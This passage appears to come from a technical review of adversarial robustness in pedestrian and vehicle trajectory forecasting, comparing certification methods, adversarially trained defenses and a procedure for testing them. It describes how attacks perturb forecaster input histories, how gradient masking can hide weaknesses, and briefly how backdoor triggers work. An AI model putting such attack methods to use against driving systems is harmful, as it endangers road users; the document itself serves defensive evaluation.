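For the second definition, *TrajRS* reports results for individual scenes. The radii below, in meters, are for one pedestrian in the Hotel scene of ETH/UCY, with $\sigma=0.3$ m and 1,000 noisy copies. A dash means the method could not certify any radius.

| Smoothed forecaster | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
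| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AgentFormer | – | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MemoNet | – | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The repeated 0.73 is the largest radius that the test can return. Even if all $n$ copies are safe, the true share could be slightly below one. A share $p$ produces $n$ safe copies out of $n$ with probability $p^n$, so the lower confidence bound is the value at which this probability equals the allowed error $\alpha$:

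$$\underline p_{\max}=\alpha^{1/n},\qquad R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

With $\alpha=0.001$ and $n=1{,}000$, $\underline p_{\max}$ is 0.9931 and $R_{\max}$ is 0.739 m, slightly more than the published figure. A two-sided interval, which leaves 0.0005 for the lower side, would give 0.9924 and 0.729 m. The 0.729 m radius matches the table, and the same calculation with $\sigma=3$ pixels gives the maximum of 7.29 pixels that recurs for MID on a drone scene. The published description specifies a one-sided bound, so the code probably differs from it.

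Trajectron++ and MID therefore passed on every noisy copy, and the test can't show which of them is more robust. Using ten times as many copies would raise the maximum radius only from about 2.4 to 3.2 times $\sigma$. Doubling $\sigma$ would double the maximum but also make the forecaster's task harder. The safety-rate curves also drop sharply because of this limit. With 10,000 copies, no scene can have a radius above about $3.2\,\sigma$, which is 0.32 m at the lowest noise level on ETH/UCY.

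### Fitting a linear substitute

*TrajPAC* doesn't modify the forecaster. It uses the term "label robustness" for closeness to the true future, and *TrajRS* bases its second definition on this property. *TrajPAC* also defines "pure robustness", which requires every forecast from an altered history to stay within $s$ of at least one forecast from the original history. Like an output bound, pure robustness doesn't require the true future and doesn't guarantee accuracy.

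To check label robustness, the method treats the forecast error as a function of the histories $X$ and approximates it near the recorded scene with a linear function $a\cdot X+b$. It randomly changes the histories by up to $r$ per coordinate, runs the forecaster on each changed version and records the error. A linear program then finds the $a$ and $b$ that minimize $\lambda$, the largest gap between the linear function and the recorded errors.

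The maximum of a linear function over these changes is easy to compute, because each coordinate simply moves by $r$ in its harmful direction. If $e_0$ is the substitute's value at the recorded histories, the upper bound on the error is

$$e_0+r\sum_i|a_i|+\lambda .$$

Suppose $e_0$ is 0.5 m, the coefficients' absolute values sum to 6, $r$ is 0.03 m and $\lambda$ is 0.2 m. The bound is $0.5+0.18+0.2=0.88$ m, so the scene passes with a threshold of 1 m. If the bound exceeds the threshold, the method searches for a change that actually makes the forecast unsafe. It returns "no" if it finds one and "unknown" otherwise.

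The substitute may miss some changes, so the guarantee is only "probably approximately correct" (PAC). With $T$ positions per history and $m$ pedestrians, it needs

$$K\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon}\Big(\ln\frac1\eta+2Tm+1\Big)$$

samples to be confident, with probability $1-\eta$, that the gap exceeds $\lambda$ for at most a share $\epsilon$ of random changes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues set both values to 0.01. With eight positions per history, that takes about 4,300 samples for one pedestrian and 33,000 for ten. To limit the number, they first identify the most influential coordinates and then refit only those with new samples. In total, they used 42,000 samples per scene for Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, 32,000 for MemoNet and 7,000 for MID. MID's second fit had 3,000 samples, which by their formula is enough for at most nine coordinates.

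They tested 15 pedestrians from ETH/UCY with $r=3$ cm and a label-robustness threshold of 1 m. PGD attacks on Trajectron++ and AgentFormer didn't break any case the method had passed. The coefficients also indicate which positions matter most. In the scene they examined, these were mainly the latest positions and often the pedestrian's own path.

### How the two guarantees compare

| | TrajPAC | TrajRS, best path | TrajRS, all paths |
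|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster covered | Original | Smoothed | Smoothed |
| Limit on changes | 3 cm per coordinate in the main tests | Joint L2 radius, computed for each scene | Joint L2 radius, computed for each scene |
| Samples per scene | 7,000 to 42,000 | 10,000 noisy copies, 20 paths each | 1,000 noisy copies, 1,000 paths each |
| Changes covered | At least 99% of random ones | Every change within the radius | Every change within the radius |
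| Confidence | 99% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

For security, the most important difference is which changes each guarantee covers, because an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. A single pedestrian's history has 16 coordinates. If a change is uniformly random, the chance that all 16 move in their harmful directions is $1/2^{16}$, or about 0.0015%. A guarantee that allows exceptions for 1% of random changes could therefore hold even if every change of this kind made the forecast unsafe.

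Random samples can miss harmful changes. In one published case, with changes of up to 10 cm per coordinate, the worst random sample gave MemoNet an ADE of 1.14 m, while an attack reached 1.19 m. The attack's error was still below the substitute's upper bound of 1.49 m. This margin makes the method safer in practice than its formal guarantee suggests, but it may not always be large enough.

Bahari and colleagues make the related criticism that the substitute depends on the noise distribution used to fit it. *TrajRS* objects that TrajPAC can give at best a lower bound on the original forecaster's robust radius, and describes its own radius as "theoretically exact". An exact radius would require knowing the true share of safe copies. A radius computed from samples is also a lower bound, as the 0.73 m results show.

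*TrajPAC*, which predates TrajRS and doesn't discuss smoothing, calls its guarantee "far stronger" than one from a confidence interval, because the fitted model supports it. This is reasonable for estimates of how often random changes cause errors. It doesn't apply to TrajRS, where the smoothing theorem extends the estimated share to every change within the radius.

TrajRS's criticism of Bahari and colleagues, that they certify only the single best path, applies to their preprint but not to the conference version.

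Neither method is clearly faster. Zhang, Xu and colleagues say theirs takes seconds, but that excludes sampling. At their published rates, 42,000 samples take about 13 minutes for Trajectron++, and 7,000 take more than 14 hours for MID. *TrajRS* calls its efficiency competitive but gives no run times. Running MID at that rate on 10,000 noisy copies of each of 500 scenes would take over a year, so the TrajRS experiments must have sampled much faster.

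### What the TrajRS certificate leaves out

A car can't compute this certificate while driving, because counting safe copies requires knowing the true future. Under the first definition, even choosing the output path requires knowing the true future. The certificate is therefore a way to evaluate forecasters on recorded scenes.

It also doesn't cover the path the smoothed forecaster returns. The theorem guarantees that at least half of the noisy runs remain safe after an attack, but the algorithm checks the returned medoid only on the unmodified history. A medoid can be unsafe even when most paths are safe. Suppose that after an attack, 17% of the paths run 2 m ahead of the true path, 17% run 2 m behind it and 17% run 2 m to its left. The other 49% run 2.5 m to its right. With $s=2$ m, 51% of the paths are safe. But the paths on the right have the smallest average distance to the others,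 1.85 m compared with at least 2.73 m, so the medoid is one of them and the returned path is unsafe.

*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) certifies the returned forecast. The method groups forecasts from noisy copies of the input history into clusters, averages each cluster after removing outliers, and returns one of the averages with a probability proportional to the cluster's size. It then computes a lower bound on the probability that the returned path stays inside a set of boxes, one for each certified cluster. The bound holds for every change to the history within a given radius. Computing it doesn't require the true future, but the boxes may not be near that future. The proof also assumes that forecasts are divided into clusters the same way for the original and altered histories, although the algorithm bases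 the division on the history it receives. Using more clusters can weaken the bound.

The certified $R$, like the radius of an output bound, limits the combined change to all the histories, whereas the two definitions allow each history to change by up to $r$. If all $m$ histories change equally, each can change by at most $R/\sqrt m$. With a radius of 0.73 meters and nine pedestrians, that is 0.24 meters per history, or 8.6 cm at each of its eight positions if the change is spread evenly. If only one pedestrian's history changed, each of its positions could move by 26 cm.

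Under Figueiredo and colleagues' conversion, 0.73 m spread over the nine pedestrians' 144 coordinates is 6 cm per coordinate. This is twice the limit in TrajPAC's main tests.

### A forecaster that always predicts standing still

A forecaster that ignores the history and always predicts standing still, like the one with output boxes of zero size, can also earn the maximum TrajRS radius. Set the origin at the pedestrian's true current position, so that the forecast is $(0,0)$ for all twelve future steps. If the pedestrian walks straight ahead at speed $v$, the distance to the forecast after $t$ steps of 0.4 seconds is $0.4\,t\,v$, and

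$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{12}\sum_{t=1}^{12}0.4\,t\,v=2.6\,v .$$

With a threshold of 2 m, the forecast is safe for any speed up to $2/2.6=0.77$ m/s. Every noisy copy passes, so with 1,000 copies and $\sigma=0.3$ m the certified radius is 0.73 m, the same as for Trajectron++ and MID in the Hotel scene. If the forecaster instead repeated the last position in the history, an attacker could shift the forecast by moving that position, but for a pedestrian walking at 0.5 m/s the forecast would still be safe against any shift of up to 0.7 m.

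Larger thresholds make the test even easier to pass. At $s=5$ m, the highest value in the Hotel tests, the constant forecast passes for speeds up to 1.92 m/s, which is faster than most people walk. A threshold closer to the forecasters' normal errors would exclude more useless forecasts. On ETH/UCY, the original forecasters' average ADE is between 0.21 and 0.29 m, so even a 2 m threshold is about seven to ten times as large.

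The constant forecast gets the same certified radius as Trajectron++ at $s=5$ m, but its clean ADE for a pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s is 3.4 m, more than ten times the original forecasters' averages. Certified radii are therefore useful for comparing forecasters only alongside their clean errors.

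## Testing a defense on attacks it was not trained on

The adversarially trained forecasters have no certificates, so the evidence that they are robust is that particular attacks do less damage to them. Jiao and colleagues cite earlier research in which adversarial training protected mainly against the kind of attack used in training. An attacker on the road can use a different kind, so a good test has to include attacks that the developers didn't train on.

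### How an attack can be new

An attack can differ from the training attack in six ways:

- its goal, such as forward error instead of sideways error
- its size, meaning how far it may move each position
- its physical limits, such as those on steering and braking
- its optimizer, such as particle swarm optimization instead of PGD
- the number of consecutive forecasts that a single altered path has to mislead
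- the input it changes, such as the map or another vehicle's track

Each published test of an adversarially trained forecaster changes only one or two of these. The table compares each test with the attack used in training.

| Test | Goal | Size limit | Physical limits | Optimizer | Forecasts attacked | Input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSAT across goals, Jiao and colleagues | New | Same | Same | Same | One | Same |
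| RobustTraj under the 2022 search attack, Cao and colleagues | Same | Same | New | PGD with scaling | One | Same |
| RobustTraj with a planner, Cao and colleagues | Same | Same | Same | PGD averaged over random draws | Several | Same |
| Training on search or vehicle-model paths, *AdvDO* | Same | Similar | New | PGD on positions or controls | One | Same |

All of these attacks change a road user's history, and none changes the map. Zhang and colleagues also recompute speed and similar features from the altered positions, so their attack doesn't cover cases where a sensor reports the right position but the wrong heading.

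In tests without a defense, removing half or all of the surrounding vehicles made no clear difference to the error under attack. This suggests that the tracks of surrounding vehicles matter little to an undefended forecaster. A defended forecaster could be different, because training that makes it rely less on a car's own history may make it rely more on the map and the surrounding vehicles.

### SSAT under attacks with different goals

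Jiao and colleagues trained a separate copy of the forecaster on Argoverse 1 against each of three attack goals, then tested every copy against all three. The goals were to increase overall ADE, error to the right, or error toward the front. All figures are in meters, and the last two columns show only error in the attacked direction.

| Training | Attack used in training | ADE attack | Sideways attack | Forward attack |
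|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | None | 5.17 | 1.58 | 3.59 |
| Standard | ADE | 3.76 | 0.83 | 2.66 |
| Standard | Sideways | 4.28 | 0.59 | 3.01 |
| Standard | Forward | 3.33 | 0.60 | 1.64 |
| SSAT | ADE | 3.24 | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| SSAT | Sideways | 4.02 | 0.59 | 2.52 |
| SSAT | Forward | 3.28 | 0.52 | 1.30 |

With standard training, training on forward attacks also protected against sideways attacks. It reduced sideways error to 0.60 m, almost the same as training on sideways attacks did. But protection did not carry over from sideways to forward attacks. Training on sideways attacks left a forward error of 3.01 m, compared with 1.64 m after training on forward attacks.

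The copy trained on forward attacks also did better under the ADE attack than the copy trained on that attack (3.33 m versus 3.76 m), so training on an attack isn't always the best preparation for it. This may be because the ADE attack has no fixed direction, so its gradient may pull the forecast in different directions between rounds and make the training signal less consistent. If developers can train against only one attack, these results favor the forward attack.

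SSAT had a lower error than standard training in all six tests on an attack goal not used in training. The improvement was largest after training on ADE attacks, where SSAT's forward error was 0.15 m above that of the SSAT copy trained on forward attacks. With standard training, this gap was 1.02 m. As in the averaged results, the labels contributed little to the improvement. SSAT's forward error was 1.45 m with them and 1.49 m without them.

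SSAT helped much less in the hardest case. After training on sideways attacks, the network's forward error was still 1.22 m higher than that of the copy trained on forward attacks, compared with a gap of 1.37 m under standard training. SSAT's errors are lower overall, but the network must still be trained on forward attacks, or on attacks that include forward error, to resist forward attacks well.

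Every attack in these tests used PGD with the same 1 m limit, so the results show how SSAT handles a new attack goal, but not a new perturbation size or optimizer. The tests also leave out leftward and rearward error. A rearward attack would show whether the network had merely learned to predict shorter paths, which would also lower its forward error.

### RobustTraj under a weaker attack

Cao and colleagues trained RobustTraj on attacks that could make any shift within the L-infinity bound. They tested it and older defenses on both this kind of attack and Zhang and colleagues' search attack, which limits speed and acceleration. The table gives best-of-5 ADE in meters for AgentFormer on nuScenes.

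| Defense | Any shift, 0.5 m | Any shift, 1 m | Search attack, 0.5 m | Search attack, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.09 | 8.57 | 2.62 | 3.34 |
| Augmentation and smoothing in training | 4.14 | 6.62 | 2.72 | 3.44 |
| Detection, then smoothing | 4.45 | 7.59 | 2.58 | 3.29 |
| Standard adversarial training | 3.81 | 6.81 | 2.86 | 3.52 |
| RobustTraj | 2.73 | 2.86 | 2.14 | 2.21 |

RobustTraj is clearly the best of these defenses under both attacks. The same is true for Social-GAN, where RobustTraj reduced the error under the search attack with a 1 m limit from 8.08 m without a defense to 5.49 m.

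But the search attack is a mild test. At the 1 m limit, it raised the undefended AgentFormer's error by 1.48 m, 78% less than the attack without physical limits did. Every change the search attack may make is also within the L-infinity bound, so its true worst-case error can't be higher than the broader attack's. If RobustTraj had done worse under the search attack, that would have proved that the original attack had missed more harmful changes. RobustTraj did better, but that would be expected even if the original attack had missed some.

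The older defenses show why a test with realistic limits is still useful. Under the broad attack at 1 m, they reduced AgentFormer's error by 23% and 11%, close to the 26% and 12% that Zhang and colleagues had reported on Apolloscape. Under the search attack, which they were designed to resist, they made almost no difference because the loss of clean accuracy canceled the small gain in robustness. Augmentation with smoothing raised the error by 3%, and detection with smoothing lowered it by about 1%.

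Even the ranking of defenses can change with the test. For AgentFormer under the broad attack with a 1 m limit, smoothing in both training and testing gave a lower error than smoothing only at test time (6.79 m against 7.44 m). On Argoverse 1, Jiao and colleagues found that smoothing only at test time gave the lower error under their ADE attack (4.32 m against 4.67 m).

### Why RobustTraj's error barely grows with the attack

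RobustTraj's robust ADE is 2.73 m at the 0.5 m attack limit and 2.86 m at the 1 m limit. The two figures appear to come from separately trained copies of AgentFormer, since their clean errors also differ (1.91 and 1.95 m). The published results cover each copy only at the limit used in its training. The copy trained on larger attacks may be more robust, in which case the small difference between the two figures would not be a concern. Attacking both copies at both limits would test this.

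Some results don't fit this explanation well. Standard adversarial training also used a separate copy of the model for each limit, yet its error rose from 3.81 to 6.81 m. With RobustTraj, Social-GAN's error rose from 5.20 to 6.94 m. In the smaller AgentFormer, error stayed flat at the 1 m limit only when Cao and colleagues added the loss on clean data. That loss lowered robust error by 0.45 m at the 1 m limit but only 0.05 m at 0.5 m. They argue that clean data stabilizes training, but it isn't obvious why this should help mainly against large attacks.

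Best-of-5 scoring could account for much of the flatness. In the earlier example, an attacker stretched the history by 1 m at each end, and a forecaster that extended the apparent motion was off by an average of 5.3 m. If the forecaster instead hedged by spreading its five paths evenly over all the speeds that the true car might have, the closest path's average error would always be at most 1.07 m. The attack added 0.91 m to RobustTraj's error, so hedging is a realistic explanation. Reporting the average error over all five paths as well would test this. If that error is large, the forecaster is hedging, and a planner that has to allow for all five paths gains less from the defense than the best-of-5 score suggests.

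Hidden gradients are the more worrying possibility. PGD follows the gradient, so it fails if the gradient is zero, random or misleading, even when harmful changes exist. Suppose a forecaster rounds every position to the nearest half meter before extending the motion in a straight line. Tiny changes to the input have no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it started. The measured robust error then equals the clean error. But no position is more than 25 cm from a rounding boundary, and pushing the last position across one moves the rounded position by half a meter. If positions are half a second apart, this moves the forecast after six seconds by 6.5 m.

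Cao and colleagues removed one cause of hidden gradients by replacing random sampling in the attack with the latent mean. Training can also hide gradients, because the network learns to lower the error that a two-step PGD attack finds. It can do this by becoming less sensitive to the history or by making the gradient point the wrong way. The test with the search attack doesn't show which of these happened, since that attack also follows gradients.

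Two quick checks would help separate real robustness from hidden gradients. The first is to test the 1 m stretch suggested earlier directly. An average error above 2.86 m would prove that PGD had missed it. The second is to raise the limit to 10 m, which allows the same stretch to change the apparent speed by 13 m/s. A forecaster that uses the history should fail badly at that limit, so an error still near 3 m would mean that the attack doesn't work.

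### A test procedure

Testing a forecaster against several different attacks can make it unlikely that the tester has missed an obvious weakness, though no single attack can prove that the forecaster is robust. The procedure below describes what failure looks like at each step.

1. Attack the complete defended system, including any detector, filter, denoiser and averaging. The tester computes gradients through every part. Zhang and colleagues did this for their smoothing filter and suggest replacing a filter without usable gradients by a differentiable approximation during the search. The same works for a detector's threshold. The final score must use the real system. If this attack does much more damage than one computed against the bare forecaster, the earlier robust error was too low.

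2. Average the gradient over the system's randomness. With $n$ random draws $z_1,\dots,z_n$, the tester uses

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\delta\,E\big(f(H+\delta,z_i),F\big).$$

With $n$ draws, the random part of this gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so 100 draws reduce it to a tenth of its single-draw size. If the system returns the average of several forecasts, as mean smoothing does, the tester must instead take the gradient of the error of that average. The tester must also compute the final score on new draws, because the search may have fitted the attack to the old ones. If more draws per step produce a larger error, the original attack used too few.

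3. Run the attack until the error stops growing, for example until doubling the number of steps makes no real difference. Cao and colleagues chose 20 steps this way. The tester should keep the most harmful change found in any round, including no change at all. An average attacked error clearly below the clean error means that the attack has failed. Convergence alone proves little, because on the forecaster that rounds its input PGD converges immediately.

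4. Use several random starts and goals, and record the worst result for each history. Suppose one attack produces errors of 2 and 6 m on two scenes and another produces 6 and 2 m. Each has an average of 4 m, but an attacker who can choose between them achieves 6 m on both scenes. If an attack aimed at another goal does more damage on the main score than the attack designed for that score, the search is weak.

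5. Raise the limit in small steps, well beyond any realistic attack. The error should never fall, because a larger limit includes every smaller change. A long flat stretch is also suspicious unless the forecaster ignores the history.

6. Add attacks that don't use the defended forecaster's gradients. These include changes computed against other forecasters, gradient-free searches and simple fixed changes such as the stretch. If any of them does more damage than PGD, the gradients are probably misleading.

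Schumann and colleagues' 2025 attack study contains examples of the failures in steps 4 and 5, even though the Trajectron++ model they attacked had no defense. They ran the 2022 search attack with two position limits. The strict limit kept each altered position within 0.9 m of the original position at that moment. The loose limit required this only for the last position in the history and let the others move along the route. When the attack maximized ADE, it reached 3.073 m under the strict limit but only 2.028 m under the loose one, although the loose limit allows every change that the strict one does. Under the loose limit, an attack that maximized final error reached a higher ADE, 2.306 m. The penalty that enforces the loose limit puts extra weight on the last position, which may have held the search back.

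Testing a defense with a gradient-free attack takes little compute when the history is short. With up to 100 rounds, the particle swarm attack by Zhang and colleagues needs about 1,000 runs of the forecaster per history. It matched PGD on Apolloscape, where a history has only 12 coordinates, but it may do worse on Argoverse, where a history has 40. Schumann and colleagues warn that gradient-free attacks can be slow and unreliable, so a weak result from one is little evidence that the defense works. A tester could also use the newer threshold attack by Li and colleagues, since the true future it requires is available in testing.

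A tester can also calculate a minimum robust error without searching for an attack. Suppose two scenes differ only in one car's motion, and its two histories are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart in every coordinate. An attacker with a limit of $\varepsilon$ per coordinate can change both into the history halfway between them. A forecaster with a single fixed output $P$ must then give the same forecast for both, so its errors against the true futures $F$ and $F'$ satisfy

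$$\text{ADE}(P,F)+\text{ADE}(P,F')\;\ge\;\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}\lVert F_t-F'_t\rVert .$$

If the two futures are 8 m apart on average, the mean of the two errors is at least 4 m, whatever the network predicts. A lower result from PGD on these scenes would prove that the attack missed the worst case. Exact pairs will be rare in recorded data, but a tester can create the second drive with a vehicle model. For forecasters with several outputs, the bound applies to each path but not to the best-of-K error, because different paths can match the two futures.

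### Transferring attacks between forecasters

Zhang and colleagues measured how well an attack computed for one forecaster works on another. They divided the second forecaster's error by the first's, then averaged this ratio over ADE, FDE and the four directional errors. They tested undefended forecasters on Apolloscape.

| Forecaster attacked | Change computed against FQA | Change computed against GRIP++ | Change computed against Trajectron++ |
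|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 100% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| GRIP++ | 42.8% | 100% | 39.5% |
| Trajectron++ | 16.5% | 15.5% | 100% |

Attacks transferred fairly well to FQA and poorly to Trajectron++. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because Trajectron++ uses more features of the path, which attacks designed for a simpler forecaster don't fully exploit.

The transferred attacks affected Trajectron++ even less than its scores suggest, because its ADE and FDE aren't zero on unmodified histories. Judging by its average errors, it would score about 7 to 8% without any attack, and the transferred attacks only doubled this. FQA would score about 11% without an attack, far below the 61 to 65% it scored under attack.

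However, a direct attack raised Trajectron++'s ADE on Apolloscape from 1.31 to 7.11 m. Low damage from a transferred attack therefore doesn't show that a forecaster is safe, and developers who test a defense only this way could badly overestimate it. High damage is more informative because it proves that a harmful change exists. The best source of transferred attacks is probably an undefended copy of the same forecaster, since it uses the same features. For RobustTraj, that means computing changes against ordinary AgentFormer and applying them to the defended version.

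### Defended forecasters under attacks from 2025 and 2026

Few studies test defenses against newer attacks. The main one is the 2026 study of randomized smoothing by Schumann and colleagues, which uses the drivable attack they developed in 2025. None of the forecasters saw an attack in training, so the study tests protection against unfamiliar attacks.

The best result comes from Trajectron++ on the roundabout data. Training on control noise with a level of 0.5 m gave an ADE of 0.930 m under the strongest attack, compared with 6.335 m without smoothing. Training on position noise of the same level reduced the ADE only to 2.273 m. Control noise changes acceleration and steering, as the attack does, which may explain part of its advantage. Position noise could work better than control noise against an attack that shifts positions directly, as a lidar error would.

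Across both datasets and forecasters, the study reports 36 smoothed settings, each at attack limits of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 m. In 13 of them, the error falls at some point as the limit rises, so they fail the check in step 5. The drop is less than 2 cm in seven of these, which random noise could explain, and about 3 to 86 cm in the other six. Schumann and colleagues take the weaker link between attack size and error as a sign that smoothing reduces the attack's effect. But the same pattern would appear if the attack's search worked less well at larger limits.

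How the attack runs may be part of the problem. In the 2025 version, Schumann and colleagues start from the unmodified history and return the change from the last round. Zhang and colleagues start from a random change and return the most harmful one found. Returning the most harmful change found, and starting the search at each limit from the result for the next smaller limit, would remove most of these drops with little extra computation. Schumann and colleagues call for tests with more forecasters, datasets and attack methods.

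Neither of these studies tests RobustTraj or SSAT. A test of RobustTraj would be especially useful because its 1 m training limit includes every history that the 2025 attack can produce within its 0.9 m limit. If RobustTraj's robustness is real, it should hold against the 2025 attack. An error above 2.86 m on the same scenes would prove that the original attack had missed harmful changes.

The 2025 study by Schumann and colleagues also describes attack goals that neither defense has been tested against. An attacker may try to make the forecast follow a chosen path, make the forecaster predict a collision that won't happen so that the self-driving car brakes, or hide a real collision. ADE can miss a hidden collision, so a test has to count collisions as well.

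### Inside and outside a certified radius

A valid certificate holds for any change to the input history within its radius, regardless of the attacker's goal, optimizer or physical limits. *TrajRS* uses Gaussian noise to compute the radius, but stresses that the guarantee doesn't depend on the distribution the change comes from. If one altered path affects several consecutive forecasts, the guarantee covers each forecast as long as the change to that forecast's input history is within the radius.

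Each certificate still has a small probability of being wrong. At 99.9% confidence, a car that computes 20 new certificates a second would get at most one invalid certificate every 50 seconds on average. An invalid certificate doesn't mean that an attack is taking place.

The certificate guarantees nothing outside its radius. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) restates the theorem by Cohen and colleagues that label shares alone can't certify a larger radius. The classifier in use may still resist larger changes, but developers have to test it with attacks to find out, for example with the 1 m shifts from the adversarial training studies.

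The certified radius also applies only to the inputs that received noise, which in the pedestrian studies are recorded positions. If a car forecaster also uses a map, this kind of certificate treats the map as fixed, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who moves a lane boundary by even 1 cm. It also does not cover positions that a tracker loses.

A backdoor attack, which Schumann and colleagues mention among related work, targets the training data instead. The attacker plants examples that teach the forecaster to respond wrongly to a particular pattern, called the trigger. If developers then certify this forecaster, the certificate is valid, but the network is still compromised. The certificate doesn't limit the trigger's effect if adding the trigger requires a larger change than the radius allows. If the recorded history already contains the trigger, an output bound can be narrow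 and still contain the forecast the attacker wanted.

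## Weighing lost accuracy against robustness

Most defenses make forecasts less accurate in normal traffic. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a small change in a car's history can be an attack or the first sign of a real maneuver. Suppose a car traveling at 10 m/s starts braking at 3 m/s² half a second before the forecast. It is then only 37.5 cm behind where it would have been at constant speed, and an attacker with a 0.5 m allowance could fake that gap. A forecaster that has learned to ignore such gaps predicts that the car will travel 60 m in the next six seconds. If the car keeps braking, it stops after 12 m. Turns are just as hard to spot early, because a car that enters a curve with a 20 m radius at 5 m/s has moved only 16 cm sideways after half a second.

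### What carries over from classification

Research on image classifiers found the same conflict earlier. A classifier's robust error is its clean error plus the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but an attacker can flip. For a forecaster, ADE gives a similar bound:

$$\max_{\delta\in C}E\big(f(H+\delta),F\big)\;\le\;E\big(f(H),F\big)+\max_{\delta\in C}E\big(f(H+\delta),f(H)\big).$$

The first term on the right is the clean error, and the second is the furthest that an attacker can move the forecast. A forecaster that ignores the history has a second term of zero but a large first term. TRADES, a training method for classifiers, minimizes a weighted sum of two such terms, with an adjustable weight. Jiao and colleagues list it among the methods that either don't apply to forecasting or work poorly there, because forecasting has no class labels. But the bound requires only a distance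 between two outputs, which can be computed for forecasts, and RobustTraj's loss contains a similar pair of terms.

Robustness also seems to require more data in forecasting, as it does in image classification, since generated drives recovered much of the clean accuracy lost in RobustTraj's training. An image classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust, because a slightly altered photo of a cat still shows a cat. But no amount of data can remove the whole loss of accuracy in forecasting, because two histories less than a meter apart can lead to very different futures.

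How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a cue $x$, such as the sideways drift at the start of a lane change, shifts the true future by $kx$, and the forecaster predicts a shift of $bx$, with $b$ between 0 and $k$. An attacker can change $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ and does so in a share $q$ of histories. If the average size of $x$ is $m$, the average error is

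$$(k-b)\,m+q\,b\,\varepsilon .$$

This is lowest at $b=k$ if $m>q\varepsilon$ and at $b=0$ if $m<q\varepsilon$. With $m=0.2$ m and $\varepsilon=0.5$ m, the forecaster should use the cue fully unless attackers alter more than 40% of histories. Training only on attacked histories sets $q$ to 1, so the forecaster learns to ignore a cue that is useful in almost all real traffic.

### The 2024 survey and later exceptions

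Hagenus and colleagues identified 17 papers on evaluating or improving the robustness of forecasters. They found, citing five papers, that training on perturbations tends to worsen performance in normal situations. The survey doesn't pool the papers' error figures, so it doesn't estimate the size of the effect. In the adversarial training studies, the increase in clean ADE ranges from 3% for RobustTraj on AgentFormer to 52% for SSAT on Argoverse 2.

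The survey recommends retesting every retrained forecaster on normal data and mixing normal scenes into the training. It also points to modifying a forecaster after training as an alternative, which none of the 17 papers tested. One such modification is pruning, which removes some of a network's parameters. Research on image networks suggests that pruning can improve robustness, and a pruned forecaster might also run faster.

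In two later studies, smoothing improved some forecasters that had not been trained on perturbations. In the 2026 study by Schumann and colleagues, a low level of control noise at test time slightly improved ADAPT's clean accuracy on roundabouts, and in *TrajRS*, smoothing improved several of the pedestrian forecasters. When Schumann and colleagues also trained ADAPT on the noise, its clean error rose above the undefended level, which fits the survey's finding. They suggest that smoothing can act as regularization by countering overfitting. If so, the gain depends on how much the forecaster had overfitted. On the same roundabouts, every smoothed version of Trajectron++ was less accurate than the original.

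Training on more varied data can involve a similar tradeoff. In *STEP*, Schumann and colleagues note that the forecasters that held up better under attack after training on Argoverse 2 had been the least accurate without an attack. These forecasters therefore also had less accuracy to lose.

Clean error alone is a poor guide to robustness. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares three kinds of model trained on recorded intersection traffic. All three had similarly low errors on clean data but differed in sensitivity to attack. A developer choosing between such models may be able to gain some robustness without losing accuracy.

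### Mixing clean and attacked scenes

Mixup-SSAT adapts MixUp, an image-classification technique that trains a network on blends of two examples. With a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the blended history and target are

$$\tilde H=\lambda H_1+(1-\lambda)H_2,\qquad \tilde F=\lambda F_1+(1-\lambda)F_2 .$$

Jiao and colleagues blend attacked scenes with clean ones and report results for a mixup ratio of 2, but don't specify how they pair the scenes. If they blend each scene with its own attacked version, both have the same target, and the blended history is $H+\lambda\delta$, which is a weaker attack. If the ratio gives the attacked version twice the weight of the clean one, a 1 m shift becomes 67 cm. Blending different scenes is riskier, because the average of a left turn and a right turn is a path straight ahead.

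On Argoverse 1, Mixup-SSAT had a clean ADE of 1.64 m and an attacked ADE of 3.73 m, compared with 1.75 m and 3.51 m for SSAT. It recovered about a third of the clean accuracy that SSAT had lost but gave up about an eighth of SSAT's gain under attack.

### The break-even share of attacks

Whether such an exchange lowers the average error depends on the share $q$ of histories that are attacked. Let $E_c$ and $E_a$ be the undefended forecaster's clean and attacked errors, and $E'_c$ and $E'_a$ those of the defended one. The average errors are $(1-q)E_c+qE_a$ and $(1-q)E'_c+qE'_a$, and they are equal at

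$$q^*=\frac{E'_c-E_c}{(E'_c-E_c)+(E_a-E'_a)} .$$

With a 0.5 m limit, RobustTraj raises AgentFormer's error on clean data by 0.05 m and lowers its error under attack by 2.36 m, so $q^*=0.05/(0.05+2.36)$, or about 2%. The table applies the formula to results from Cao and colleagues, Jiao and colleagues, and the 2026 study by Schumann and colleagues. Its arrows run from the undefended to the defended forecaster.

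| Forecaster, data and attack limit | Defense | Clean ADE (m) | Attacked ADE (m) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, nuScenes, 0.5 m | RobustTraj | 1.86 → 1.91 | 5.09 → 2.73 | 2% |
| AgentFormer, nuScenes, 0.5 m | Standard adversarial training | 1.86 → 2.52 | 5.09 → 3.81 | 34% |
| LaneGCN features, Argoverse 1, 1 m | Standard adversarial training | 1.43 → 1.67 | 5.17 → 3.79 | 15% |
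| LaneGCN features, Argoverse 1, 1 m | SSAT | 1.43 → 1.75 | 5.17 → 3.51 | 16% |
| LaneGCN features, Argoverse 1, 1 m | Mixup-SSAT | 1.43 → 1.64 | 5.17 → 3.73 | 13% |
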